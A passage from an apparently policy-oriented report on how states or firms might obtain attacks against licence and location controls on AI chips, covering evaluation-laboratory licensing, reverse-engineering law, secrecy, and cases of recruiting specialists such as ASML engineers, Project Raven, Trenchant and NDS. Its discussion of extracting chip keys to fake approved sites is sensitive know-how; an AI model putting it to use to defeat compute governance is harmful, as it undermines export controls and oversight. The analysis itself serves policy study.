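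*Licensing of Evaluation Facilities* (2021), from Sweden's national certification body, CSEC, sets out the licence terms for laboratories there. A licensed laboratory must have procedures for handling conflicts of interest, appoint a security manager and have all its staff sign confidentiality agreements. It must notify CSEC before a subcontractor does any evaluation work. People who helped to design a product in the past two years, or advised its supplier on obstacles to certification, should not evaluate it. CSEC renews the licence each year and can suspend or withdraw it if the laboratory breaks the rules.

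None of these terms prohibits a laboratory from attacking a product for someone other than the product's maker, and several imply that the laboratory has other business. CSEC says that evaluations under its scheme should be "one of the business objectives" of the laboratory, and it requires information about evaluations in progress but not about other jobs. It also forbids laboratories to use their licensed status to promote services outside the scheme, which would be unnecessary if they offered no such services.

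CSEC requires laboratories to have procedures to ensure that they do not "jeopardise the reputation of the Scheme or the Certification Body", a general term that could cover work commissioned by a hostile client. If a newspaper revealed that a Swedish laboratory had broken an American AI chip for a foreign government, CSEC could plausibly use this term to suspend the laboratory's licence. But CSEC does not define what would harm its reputation. It can also act only on what it finds out, and its terms do not require laboratories to report suspicious requests.

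The international requirements have a similar focus. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2021) supplements the general standard for laboratories that evaluate security products. Its impartiality rules bar evaluators from judging products they developed or advised on. Its confidentiality rules restrict who may see the evaluation report and require the laboratory to guard proprietary information, including from staff who don't need to know it.

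These duties protect the people who pay for evaluations. A laboratory that had certified an AI chip could not give the maker's design documents to a hostile client or use them on the client's behalf. If the maker had never hired the laboratory, the duties would not stop the laboratory from attacking its chips for any client who could buy one. Under these texts, the licence governs how a laboratory conducts evaluations and largely leaves the laboratory to choose its other clients. Terms in other countries, or in a chipmaker's own contracts, may be stricter than Sweden's.

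The EU also funded EXFILES, a project that ran from 2020 to 2023 to extract evidence from criminals' encrypted phones. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, a consortium of five law enforcement agencies, universities and security companies worked on software methods, hardware methods and combinations of the two. The project borrowed ideas from security assessments under the Common Criteria, the international standard that evaluation laboratories apply. CORDIS's summary of the results lists "testing laboratories" among the participants.

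CEA-Leti, a French research institute that also runs a licensed evaluation laboratory, was the technical coordinator of the European project EXFILES. The Barcelona microelectronics institute IMB-CNM names Riscure, a Dutch chip security company, as another partner. CEA's *Criminality, Terrorism, and Encrypted Data* (2024) reports about a hundred "case studies" solved. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European project EXFILES hacks the latest cryptophones* (2023) says the project made an important contribution to opening hundreds of phones.

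In EXFILES, people from the evaluation business attacked products for clients other than the maker, openly and with public money. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the phone makers agreed. The clients were European police forces pursuing lawful investigations, and the project explicitly addressed ethics and law. EXFILES shows that at least some evaluators don't refuse this kind of work on principle, but a laboratory that helps its own country's police might still turn away a foreign government that wants to unlock AI chips.

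Fear of losing income probably restrains evaluation laboratories more than the licence does. Chipmakers are their regular customers and deal with them constantly. Under ENISA's scoring rules, for example, a chipmaker may challenge the score an evaluator gives an attack, and the certification body decides if the two cannot agree. A laboratory also needs steady evaluation work to keep its staff and instruments busy. A chipmaker that learned the laboratory had secretly broken its product, or a competitor's, would have good reason to take its business elsewhere.

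### What firms promise about their clients

Consultancies and exploit developers that do not evaluate products for certification have no such licence to lose. The law and their own rules limit what they do, and the public knows those rules mostly from the companies' statements and press reports.

Unciphered decides whom to help based on who owns the coins. In its open letter to Thomas, it rejects the slogan that whoever holds the keys owns the coins, and says it helps people recover what is rightfully theirs. The company employs "legal minds" alongside its engineers, which suggests that it takes the question of ownership seriously. The letter does not mention the drive maker's consent.

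Other firms select clients by type. Vice's *Hacking Startup ‘Azimuth Security’ Unlocked the San Bernardino iPhone* identifies Azimuth, a small Australian firm, as the FBI's supplier, and reports that it and similar companies typically provide their tools to democratic governments. Azimuth had supplied the FBI, Australia's intelligence services, Britain and Canada through a partner firm run by former spies. Journalists are describing the firms' usual practice, which can change with a firm's owners or finances. In March 2026, SecurityWorldMarket's *New digital forensic investigation tool to access mobile devices* reported that a French company had launched a phone-access tool designed for investigative authorities. The tool is a finished product rather than commissioned work, but the company also selects customers by type.

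The two tests would give very different results for the likely clients of an attack on AI chips. A data-centre company that had lawfully bought its processors would pass an ownership test, even if it wanted to escape a licence condition. A firm that sells only to democratic governments would turn that company away, but might accept a democratic state that wanted to free its data centres from another country's controls. Neither test depends on whether the attack would defeat an export restriction or a treaty. Both are also voluntary policies, so a chipmaker could not enforce them if it were harmed by a firm breaking its own rule.

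A policy that protected governed AI chips would have to be more specific. It could bar the firm from attacking these chips without the maker's written consent, and let an outside auditor inspect the firm's client files. Such a policy would still bind only the firms that adopted it.

Britain and France began a broader effort in 2024, the Pall Mall Process, to limit the spread and misuse of commercial hacking tools. More than twenty governments have since endorsed its *Code of Practice for States* of April 2025, agreeing to use such tools responsibly, oversee the trade in their own territory and favour responsible suppliers when buying. The commitments are voluntary, and China and Russia have not joined.

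The code places no duties on a laboratory unless a government turns the code's commitments into law or makes them a condition of public contracts. It also fits chip attacks poorly. The process grew out of concern about spyware and hackers for hire, who break into other people's systems, but a laboratory that opens a processor at its owner's request is not obviously intruding on anyone. A government that had endorsed the code could also commission such an attack and argue, with some justification, that it had acted lawfully and under proper oversight.

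### When taking a chip apart is lawful

Reverse engineering means studying a product to work out how it functions. American and European law both allow much of it without the maker's permission. The law is stricter when someone defeats a technical lock, and stricter still when someone does so as a paid service.

Among the American laws that apply to this work, trade secret law is the most permissive. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 excludes reverse engineering from the "improper means" of obtaining a secret, so a laboratory can buy a chip on the open market and study how it works without stealing a secret. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 protects a circuit's layout against copying, but it permits reproducing the layout to teach, analyse or evaluate the ideas in it. That exception easily covers photographing a chip layer by layer for analysis.

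The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 is more restrictive. Section 1201 prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately prohibits trafficking in technology or services designed mainly for that purpose. A chip's firmware is usually a copyrighted work in this sense, though its circuit is not. If a licence check on an AI chip also controls access to the firmware, a laboratory that sells a way around the check may be committing an offence. A first wilful offence for commercial gain carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $500,000.

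It is uncertain whether such a check would qualify. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a federal appeals court considered a printer that accepted a toner cartridge only after a cryptographic exchange. The court held that the exchange did not control access to the printer's software, because anyone who bought the printer could read that software directly. Encrypted firmware on an AI chip would give the maker a better argument. Courts also disagree about how closely circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement, so a careful lawyer could not promise a laboratory that the work was legal.

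Most of the exceptions in section 1201 are narrow. One covers security testing authorised by the computer's owner or operator, even without the maker's permission. But it applies to people who test for flaws in good faith, which hardly describes a client who wants to run unlicensed chips. Others allow encryption research and work to make programs compatible with each other. A much broader exception covers lawfully authorised investigative, security and intelligence work by American governments and their contractors. The FBI's supplier could rely on it in the United States, but a laboratory working for a foreign government could not.

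European law is similar. The 2016 Trade Secrets Directive allows people to learn a product's secrets by disassembling and testing it, provided that the product is publicly available or lawfully in their possession and no legal duty prevents them from doing so. The 1987 directive on chip layouts allows copying for analysis. The 2009 Software Directive lets a lawful user observe and test a program and, in some circumstances, decompile it (translate it back into a form that people can read). But it also requires member states to act against people who circulate, or hold for commercial purposes, tools whose only intended purpose is to remove a program's protection without authorisation.

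Contracts can limit this freedom. The European directive allows agreements that forbid reverse engineering, and American courts have enforced similar clauses in software licences. A chipmaker could therefore prohibit its customers from having a processor opened. This would bind the customers who signed, but a laboratory that obtained a chip elsewhere might never have agreed to it.

The legality of the work also depends on how the client obtained the chips. In Europe, smuggled processors may fail the condition of lawful possession, unless the same model is on public sale. US export law also restricts work on goods that a person knows were exported illegally. A client that uses an extracted key to impersonate a chip in a report to the authorities also risks prosecution for fraud or false statements, and a laboratory that knew of the plan could be liable for helping.

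A laboratory in the United States or Europe has a strong legal defence for studying a chip but a weak one for selling a way to remove its controls. This distinction is hard to enforce because the two jobs look alike until the last stage. A client can truthfully describe the first stage as research without mentioning the rest. The distinction may not apply to a laboratory that is in a country with other rules or is working for its own government.

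### Keeping the result secret

The FBI did not tell Apple about the flaw, and Reisinger (2016), in *FBI*, reports its explanation. American agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a vulnerability to the manufacturer. The FBI said it could not use this process because it had bought the method without the rights to the technical details, so it did not know enough about the flaw to submit it. Comey was more direct about the agency's interest in keeping the method working: "We tell Apple, then they're going to fix it".

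News organisations sued for the records, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Associated Press v. FBI* (2017) summarises the ruling. The judge let the FBI withhold both the vendor's name and the price because publishing them could reasonably be expected to harm national security. She found that the vendor faced no real competition, so she rejected the argument that the price was confidential business information. The secrecy therefore depended on the client being a government agency. A private client would not have that protection in a lawsuit, although freedom of information laws would not apply to its files in the first place.

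Even so, details came out. Officials and a senator revealed the price, and the vendor's name became public about five years after the phone was opened. An anonymous source had told Vice about the tool years before publication. In the meantime, an unsubstantiated report had credited a different company. iTnews' *Australian cyber security consultancy reportedly helped unlock San Bernardino iPhone* relays the *Washington Post*'s account that the method had become useless within months, so the client kept its supplier's name out of the press for far longer than the attack was useful.

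Disclosing a weakness would affect chips differently from phones. Apple can correct software on phones it has already sold, but a chipmaker cannot rewire a chip in someone else's data centre. If the weakness is in the circuit, disclosure may lead to a better design for the next generation, but the old chips stay exposed. The maker's main remedy is to revoke an extracted key. A client that uses the key to make a smuggled chip appear to be at an approved site therefore needs lasting secrecy. Even if the laboratory leaks nothing, an inspector could uncover the deception by visiting the site and finding no chip there.

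A state that openly removes an operating licence from its own chips needs much less secrecy. It may want to hide the laboratory's name to protect a useful supplier, but the controls stay defeated even if the attack becomes known. The need for secrecy is therefore a serious obstacle only for covert uses.

Unciphered, by contrast, wanted publicity because it brings in customers, so it demonstrated its attack to *Wired* and announced it publicly. But it redacted some names from its open letter, citing existing agreements or obligations, which shows that even a firm seeking publicity can keep part of its work confidential. The known cases are a biased sample because they exclude any commission that stayed secret.

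### How far reputation deters

A laboratory's directors might refuse a hostile commission simply because they have too much to lose. Suppose a laboratory earns €10 million a year from chipmakers, exposure would end this business for five years, and the directors put the chance of exposure at one in ten. Accepting the job would then cost the laboratory an expected €5 million in revenue, not counting the risk of prosecution or of losing staff who disapproved. That is several times what the FBI paid for a method of unlocking an iPhone. A wealthy state could offer more, but an unusually large fee would make the directors suspicious.

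The client could instead go to a firm with less at stake. A consultancy that never evaluates chips has no licence to lose and may earn nothing from chipmakers. It may already make its living by breaking products without their makers' consent. Such firms are not necessarily less skilled, as Unciphered and Azimuth show.

Unlicensed firms also have reputations to protect, but with their customers. A company that supplies exploits to a few allied governments depends on their trust, and would probably lose them all if they found it secretly working for a rival. A recovery firm needs customers to believe that it will not help thieves. These concerns would deter a firm from working for a hostile state more than for a commercial owner of AI chips, who could present the job as a dispute over property they had paid for. They would hardly deter it from working for its own government, which may be its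 best customer and can offer legal protection.

Concern for its reputation restrains a laboratory least when the laboratory and its client belong to the same country and that country wants the attack to succeed. A Chinese laboratory that unlocked American chips for a Chinese data centre might gain standing at home. Foreign chipmakers could withdraw their business only if they were already customers of the laboratory.

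If a client who must look abroad approached 20 capable laboratories in turn, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of accepting, the chance that at least one would accept would be about 88 percent. If each laboratory also had a 10 percent chance of reporting the request to the maker or the authorities, and otherwise refused quietly, the client's chance of finding a willing laboratory before anyone reported it would fall to about 49 percent. These numbers are invented, and laboratories in one country would tend to respond alike rather than independently. Still, the comparison suggests that a habit of reporting suspicious requests could protect chips better than a somewhat higher rate of quiet refusals.

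Concern for their reputation probably stops most established laboratories in the United States and Europe from working for a client that openly represents a rival state. It is much less likely to stop them from working for a friendly government or a company with a plausible claim to the chips. It also gives unwelcome clients a strong reason to hide who they are.

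## Hiring laboratory staff

A client that hires the people who carry out attacks gets a skill it can use on other chips, instead of a single result. Hiring them also takes the decision away from the laboratory's directors, who may refuse a hostile contract to protect their income from chipmakers but can't turn down a job offer on an engineer's behalf.

However, the new employer has to find premises and instruments, get the recruits working together and wait for a first result. That is hard to justify for a client that wants one shared secret from one chip. Hiring makes more sense for a state or a large data-centre company that expects a new generation of governed AI chips every year or two.

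### How many people would have to move

IOActive's team had five members. A simple chip might need only two people, one for each kind of expertise that ENISA requires. An AI processor would take more, since preparing the sample, imaging it and working out the circuit could each occupy a specialist. Nobody seems to have published a figure, but five to twenty experienced people, with junior staff for routine work, is a reasonable guess.

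Recruits bring their tacit knowledge but not their old employer's instruments. The new employer can rent or buy replacements unless export controls prevent it. Colleagues are harder to replace, because a recruiter who takes one person from each of five laboratories gets five experts who have never worked together. Hiring a whole team, such as a laboratory's ion-beam group, avoids this problem but is hard to hide, because the laboratory will notice the resignations.

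Recruits should also leave behind the confidential design documents that manufacturers showed them, since copying these for a new employer would be theft. They will remember some of what they read, but that knowledge becomes less useful as designs change, and evaluators who have spent their careers on smart cards may never have seen the documents for an AI processor. Recruits also lose access to the old laboratory's image archive, its in-house software and the practice chips that manufacturers lend it.

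There is no public count of people who can do this work. ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals, estimated the world's cybersecurity workforce at about 5.5 million in 2024, but did not separate out people who attack hardware, let alone those who open chips. If, for illustration, 50 laboratories worldwide each employed ten such people, a recruiter who needed ten would have to win over one in fifty, and could probably do so by offering several times their current pay. Hiring would still be possible with so few candidates, though difficult to do quickly or quietly.

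An employer who can wait has more candidates to choose from. Failure analysts already know the instruments and could learn the security side. Retired specialists also keep much of their skill, and most legal restraints affect them least.

### The ASML engineers in Shenzhen

The most detailed public account of a state recruiting people to reproduce a guarded chip technology concerns chipmaking rather than attacks on chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and it says it has never sold one to a customer in China. A Reuters investigation, published in full by Daily Sabah as *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), reported that former ASML engineers had nevertheless built a prototype at a secret laboratory in Shenzhen, completing it in early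 2025.

The recruits included recently retired engineers and scientists born in China, who had sensitive knowledge and fewer professional obligations than people still employed. One veteran received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside the laboratory he recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases, and he was told to call them by those names at work. The aliases were meant to hide the recruits' identities from other workers at the site.

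A recruitment drive that China began in 2019 offered semiconductor experts working abroad signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. One recruit was Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology. His team at a Shanghai research institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Some recruits who had become citizens of other countries reportedly also received Chinese passports, although China officially prohibits dual citizenship.

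About 100 recent graduates helped the veterans by taking lithography parts apart and putting them back together. A camera filmed each desk, and anyone who reassembled a part successfully earned a bonus. The recordings presumably let others study what one person had worked out by trial and error, which partly substituted for years of experience. The project got parts by salvaging older ASML machines and buying on second-hand markets. Reuters' sources said the work would have been almost impossible without the people from ASML.

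The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced extreme ultraviolet light, but it had not made any working chips. Its main weakness was the optics, which ASML gets from the German company Zeiss. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The central claims come from two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, and neither the Chinese authorities nor Huawei, which reportedly coordinates the work, responded to Reuters. A second person independently confirmed the false identity cards. The evidence for the bonuses is stronger because Reuters found them in government policy documents, and patent filings support the details about Lin's team. Jacobs's *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality* calls the prototype a nonfunctional patchwork of scavenged parts. That article relays reporting from Tom's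 Hardware and argues mainly from the machine's complexity, so it does not disprove the claim that the prototype produces light. In both accounts, the prototype had made no chips.

Later evidence suggests that the recruits have helped China start developing a machine but not finish one. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reported in October 2026 that a Shanghai company had unveiled a prototype light source that performed far below commercial requirements. Experts doubted that China could develop a viable machine within a decade. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) takes the late 2030s as its starting estimate for commercial-scale machines.

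### How far lithography resembles an attack laboratory

Building a lithography machine is a far larger job than opening a chip. Low and colleagues count more than 100,000 components in each EUV machine and 5,100 suppliers to ASML. Reuters reports that China's effort involves thousands of engineers, whereas IOActive's involved five.

Even having one of ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines would not be enough to reproduce it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one had reached China, which ASML denied. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that access to a machine could speed up learning about its parts and reveal some design choices, but would not provide the experience of making the whole system work, the relationships with suppliers or the ability to maintain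 it.

Most of these obstacles hardly affect an attack laboratory. It can buy or rent an ion beam machine instead of building one, and the manufacturer can maintain it. The laboratory also has a lower standard to meet. Low and colleagues stress that a lithography machine matters only once it supports large-scale manufacturing, not when it produces light or a few chips under controlled conditions. A laboratory that wants a secret shared across chips needs to succeed on only one chip and can ruin several first. If every chip has its own key, the attack has to become routine, and the work becomes somewhat more like manufacturing.

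The ASML veterans had an easier task in one respect, because they knew the technology they were copying. Evaluators hired to attack a new AI chip would have general skills, but the design would be unfamiliar to them and built to resist such attacks. The closest equivalents to the ASML veterans would be the engineers who designed the chip's security, who work for the chipmaker.

The Shenzhen case is stronger evidence about recruitment than about what the recruits could do to an AI chip. If Reuters' sources are right, a determined state can hire senior specialists against the wishes of their former employer and several governments, and keep the hiring secret for years. A country that can support thousands of lithography engineers can also afford to staff an attack laboratory with twenty people.

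### Project Raven

Employers have already hired people for their skill in attacking software. Project Raven was a hacking operation for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and many of its staff were former US intelligence employees. They first worked for an American company, CyberPoint, which had US export licences for the work. In late 2015 and early 2016 the UAE moved the contracts to a local competitor, DarkMatter, which hired several of CyberPoint's managers.

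The US Department of State's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023), which charges three of those managers, finds that DarkMatter lacked the expertise for such operations before it hired CyberPoint's former employees. The managers had already admitted the underlying facts to prosecutors. DarkMatter offered them higher pay, and their new group worked in the same building with the same terminals and computer infrastructure as before. The group then built "zero-click" systems, which break into a device without its owner doing anything, and its operations reached thousands of targets worldwide.

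Raven shows that an employer can acquire an attack capability by hiring a team, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The client was already paying for the work, and the team was already in the country and kept its equipment. A state that hired chip evaluators from several foreign laboratories would have to recreate these conditions.

Money was evidently part of the attraction. SecurityWeek's *3 Former US Officials Charged in UAE Hacking Scheme*, an Associated Press report, quotes court documents on "significant increases" in salary. It also says that Lori Stroud, a colleague who had worked for the National Security Agency, left after seeing DarkMatter hack US citizens and then helped the FBI. Export licensing did not prevent the move. CyberPoint had warned the managers that they would need their own licences, but they did not apply. The State Department says it would have refused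 to approve some of the work if they had.

Punishment came late and was fairly mild. In September 2021, more than five years after the move, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million between them. George Mason University's *Department of Justice imposes financial penalties and employment restrictions on individuals* reports that the individual penalties ranged from $335,000 to $750,000 and that the men accepted a lifetime ban on US security clearances. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if the men complied with the terms for three years. In 2022 the State Department barred them for three years from activities covered by its arms export rules.

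The settlement did not penalize the UAE, which had received almost four years of service. The State Department's charge against Gericke also covers only the months up to February 2017, when he stopped being a "US person", a status on which much of American export law depends.

### The Trenchant sales

Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, ran Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant finds software flaws and builds tools to exploit them. Its customers are intelligence agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to Lawfare, L3Harris formed the unit from two smaller firms, one of them Azimuth, the FBI's supplier in the San Bernardino case.

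Over three years from 2022, he stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. He kept his job throughout, so the broker was buying finished components rather than recruiting him. But the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes contracts that also promised him regular payments for follow-on support. The broker was therefore also buying some of his continuing help, without having to relocate him.

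The contracts were worth up to $4 million, of which Williams reportedly received about $1.3 million. According to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*, he earned more than $2.25 million from his job in the same period, so a good salary was not enough to keep him loyal. The broker also paid far less than the tools were worth to Williams's employer, since he told the FBI that two of the eight alone were worth about $35 million to the company.

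Trenchant was slow to catch Williams. In October 2024 the FBI told the company that some of its tools had reached a foreign broker, and the company put Williams in charge of overseeing the internal investigation. A subordinate lost his job over the leak. Williams kept stealing and selling tools, even while he was meeting FBI agents to discuss the case. A chip laboratory would probably find leaked skills even harder to detect, because an extracted key doesn't show who taught the attacker, whereas the owner of stolen code may recognise it when it turns up elsewhere.

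Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods. The court later ordered him to pay $10 million in restitution to Trenchant and its parent company. The United States imposed sanctions on the broker.

His sentence was far heavier than any penalty the Raven managers faced. He had sold his employer's property to a Russian broker, while they had mainly taken their skills to a country friendly with the United States. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and prosecutors had other reasons to treat these differently, but the contrast suggests that stealing files is easier to prosecute than taking skills to a new employer.

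### Confidentiality and non-compete clauses

A confidentiality clause forbids a former employee to pass on the employer's secrets, usually for long after the job ends, but it does not forbid the use of general skill. An ion beam operator's knowledge of the best settings for a particular kind of chip could count as either. The employer also has to learn of a breach before it can act. Reuters reported that European privacy law limits ASML's ability to track former staff, and that enforcing confidentiality agreements across borders has proved difficult. ASML says it cannot control where former employees work.

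Non-compete clauses go further and bar an employee from joining a rival for a time, but their force varies widely by jurisdiction. California refuses to enforce them against ordinary employees. Germany limits them to two years and makes the employer pay at least half the person's former earnings during that period. In 2024 a South Korean court barred a former researcher at the memory maker SK Hynix from working for its American rival Micron, with a penalty of 10 million won for each day of violation. He had left in 2022 and had agreed not to join a competitor for two years, so the order had only about five months to run.

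A confidentiality clause still formally binds a retired expert, but a non-compete clause will usually have expired. An independent consultant may have signed neither with the chip's maker. Even a non-compete clause that is still in force may not cover work for a foreign ministry or a data-centre company, since neither is obviously a competitor of an evaluation laboratory.

### Trade-secret suits

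ASML's largest court victory over departing staff shows both the strength and the limits of a lawsuit. In 2014 former employees set up a company called XTAL in California. eeNews Europe's *ASML wins punitive damages in Chinese IP theft case* reports that six former employees took XTAL information about the products of Brion, an ASML subsidiary that makes lithography software. The complaint, summarised in Winston & Strawn's *California Jury Awards More Than $220 Million in Trade Secret Theft Case* (2018), alleged that XTAL persuaded ASML staff to work for it while ASML still employed them, and to copy secrets onto hard drives.

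A jury awarded ASML $223 million in November 2018, and XTAL filed for bankruptcy a month later. The final judgment in May 2019 raised the sum to $845 million and added an injunction. The figure mainly reflected the research costs XTAL had saved. ASML (2019) said it would not be able to collect the money but would own XTAL's intellectual property.

The suit ended XTAL's business in California but did not stop the people behind it from working in China. In 2022 ASML accused Dongfang Jingyuan, a Beijing company related to XTAL, of potentially stealing its trade secrets. Chinese officials regarded Dongfang Jingyuan as one of the country's most promising technology ventures, according to an article carried by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Reuters reported in 2025 that the defendant in the American case was still operating in Beijing with government support.

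It also depended on copied files and on staff working for two employers at once. A retired expert who takes no documents and teaches general methods gives a former employer few grounds to sue. Under US trade secret law, a court may not stop someone from taking a job merely because of what that person knows. Independent experts are in a similar position, although a past client could sue one who used its confidential designs.

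Reuters could not establish whether anyone had taken legal action against the former ASML staff in the Shenzhen project.

### Limits on former intelligence staff

In early 2021, the CIA wrote to its former officers about a "detrimental trend" of foreign governments hiring former officers to build up their spying capabilities. In 2022, Congress barred former employees of US intelligence agencies who had held certain sensitive posts from doing intelligence, military or security work for a foreign government, or for a company it controls, within 30 months of leaving. Congress later made the ban permanent for a few countries, including China and Russia.

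This is one of the few restraints that continue after a person retires, and it applies whether or not they take any documents. But for most countries it lapses after two and a half years. It also covers only people who once worked for American intelligence, so it might apply to a former state chip analyst but would not apply to a career evaluator at a private laboratory.

### Taiwanese and South Korean rules on key technology

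Taiwan and South Korea have gone further than most countries in treating industrial knowledge as a matter of national security, because their economies depend on chips that Chinese companies would like to make.

Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to punish economic espionage involving "national core key technologies" with up to 12 years in prison. The government's first list of these technologies, published in December 2023, includes chip security as well as chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below. A separate law requires people who work on listed technologies with substantial government funding to get approval before travelling to China, and this requirement can last for three years after they leave the job. The travel rule could delay a recently retired specialist, but it would not affect someone who retired earlier or whose work had only private funding. The espionage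 offence applies only when a trade secret is involved.

South Korea sets a minimum of three years in prison for knowingly leaking a designated "national core technology" for use abroad. Amendments that took effect in 2025 raised the maximum fine to 6.5 billion won and extended liability to brokers who arrange a leak. A separate 2022 law lets companies that own strategic technologies sign agreements with key specialists that limit later moves to foreign competitors. A retired expert who signed one is bound until it expires, but an independent consultant probably never signed one.

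Both countries wrote their rules mainly with production in mind. Taiwan's listing of chip security might cover some knowledge of attacks, but a prosecutor would have to show that a particular method was a protected secret and not part of an engineer's general training. Neither country can do much about an evaluator who trained in Europe and moves from there.

### Dutch plans to screen researchers

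The Netherlands, home to ASML and several companies that test chip security, has tried to control who gains access to sensitive knowledge. Tweakers' *Nederlands kabinet wil vanaf medio 2027 technologiewetenschappers screenen* describes a 2025 government plan to screen about 8,000 researchers and master's students a year, whatever their origin, before they could work with sensitive technology such as microchips or AI. The screening was to begin in mid-2027 and cover universities, colleges and research institutes.

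The Dutch government quickly scaled back its screening plans in 2026. In May the cabinet abandoned a parallel idea of screening staff at companies, including chipmakers. Punt's *Geen screening kennisveiligheid voor bedrijfsleven, besluit kabinet* (2026) reports that it did so because officials could not decide which companies to include, the number might have run into thousands, and the checks would have cost tens of millions of euros a year. In June the education minister, Rianne Letschert, also dropped broad screening of researchers. Punt's *Opnieuw uitstel screening van wetenschappers in gevoelige vakgebieden* (2026) reports that institutions would instead get €80 million over five years to improve their own precautions.

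A narrower version is still possible. The Dutch government's *Stand van zaken haalbaarheidsanalyse screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), a 30 October letter to parliament, says the minister is studying whether limited screening is feasible. A few days later, Vox magazine's *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026) reported that students might be exempt and that fewer subjects might count as sensitive.

Screening could stop a foreign state from sending someone to a Dutch university to learn the methods, but it would not cover an experienced evaluator who leaves a private laboratory or a consultant who works alone. Even the original plan would have missed the retired ASML engineers, because it checked people joining a public institution rather than people leaving a company.

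## Buying or founding a laboratory

Engineers hired one at a time start out as a team that has never worked together. An investor can avoid this by buying a laboratory with an established team, or can found one and accept that it will take longer. Either way, the investor decides which jobs the laboratory takes and can choose to bear the loss if chipmakers take their business elsewhere.

### Buying, sharing, sponsoring or founding

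The buyer of a working laboratory gets its people and instruments, plus what recruits would have to leave behind, including unpublished notes on past attacks. The laboratory may also hold reports on weaknesses in products it has evaluated. Confidentiality agreements cover those reports, and a chipmaker that distrusted the new owner would ask for its documents back and send no more work. That could ruin the purchase for a commercial buyer, but a state that wanted only the skill might not care. The deal is hard to hide because the parties usually announce it, and customers and certification bodies will want to know who the new owner is.

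A minority share is cheaper and less conspicuous than full ownership. The shareholder can learn what the laboratory can do and may get a seat on the board, but it cannot simply order an attack on a chip. The holding will normally appear in a shareholder list or in the shareholder's own accounts, where few people would think to look.

A company that sponsors a university laboratory pays for equipment and students. Academics usually publish, so the sponsor seldom gets exclusive results, but it gets to know the researchers and may later hire them. Researchers often thank their sponsors by name in papers and theses.

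Founding a laboratory usually takes longest and leaves the fewest traces. A company that adds one to its existing research department may not have to register anything, and its instrument purchases may not attract attention because failure analysts order the same equipment. A laboratory that never certifies products needs no evaluation licence, so no certification body will inspect it. The cost would not deter a large data-centre company. Fifteen specialists at $300,000 each would cost $4.5 million a year, and the instruments might add several million dollars at the start.

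### The NDS laboratory in Haifa

The closest precedent for a wealthy firm is NDS, a British-Israeli company controlled by Rupert Murdoch's News Corp, which made the smart cards that let subscribers watch Sky and other satellite channels. By 1994 pirates had broken its cards and were selling counterfeits. Chenoweth (2002), in *Breaking the pay-TV code-breakers*, reports that in 1996 NDS set up a covert operation against them, hiring a former army counter-intelligence officer, among others, and putting a group of hackers on its payroll. The hackers reported on the pirates and tested both NDS's cards and those of its rivals.

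Oliver Kömmerling, a young German known for breaking pay-TV cards, says he advised NDS from mid-1996. By his account, he helped the company set up a research laboratory in Haifa by early 1997, and recruited and trained all the engineers there. His expertise is clear from a text he published in 1999 with the researcher Markus Kuhn, which became one of the standard works on reverse-engineering smart cards. If his dates are right, NDS had a laboratory less than a year after engaging him.

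NDS had some advantages that a newcomer to AI chips would lack. It already made pay-TV cards, so it understood the products it was opening, and a rival's card cost tens of dollars, while an AI chip costs tens of thousands. Some of its work also needed little equipment. Christopher Tarnovsky, an American hacker whom NDS hired under an assumed name, told Wired that the company had set him up in a small laboratory in California. According to Wired's *From the Eye of a Legal Storm, Murdoch's Satellite-TV Hacker Tells All*, he began with a computer, some set-top boxes, sample cards and NDS's own source code. His salary started at $65,000 a year and had reached about $245,000, with bonuses, by the time he left in 2007.

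### The Canal+ lawsuit

In March 2002 the French broadcaster Canal+, whose card technology competed with NDS's, sued NDS in California. It alleged that the Haifa laboratory had extracted the code from Canal+ smart cards and that NDS had arranged for a pirate website, DR7.com, to publish it on 26 March 1999. Large numbers of counterfeit cards appeared in Italy late that year. *Satellite Espionage?* (Leonard, 2003) reports that pre-tax losses at Telepiu, the Canal+ service in Italy, grew from $187 million in 1999 to $255 million in 2000. Canal+ put its total loss at more than $1 billion and asked for three times that amount.

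Its main witness was Kömmerling, who said in a sworn statement that he had taught NDS how to extract the Canal+ code, and that in early 1999 he had received a written summary of the code the laboratory extracted. He recognised the file on DR7.com as the same one. His evidence about the laboratory was first-hand, but on the leak he was repeating what NDS employees had told him. He had also fallen out with the company, according to Leonard. But NDS owned 40 percent of his consultancy, ADSR, when he gave his statement.

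Canal+ accused Tarnovsky of passing the code to the website, which he denied. Chenoweth points out that Canal+ also had to prove that NDS's management had told him to do it, because otherwise he would have been "just another rogue employee".

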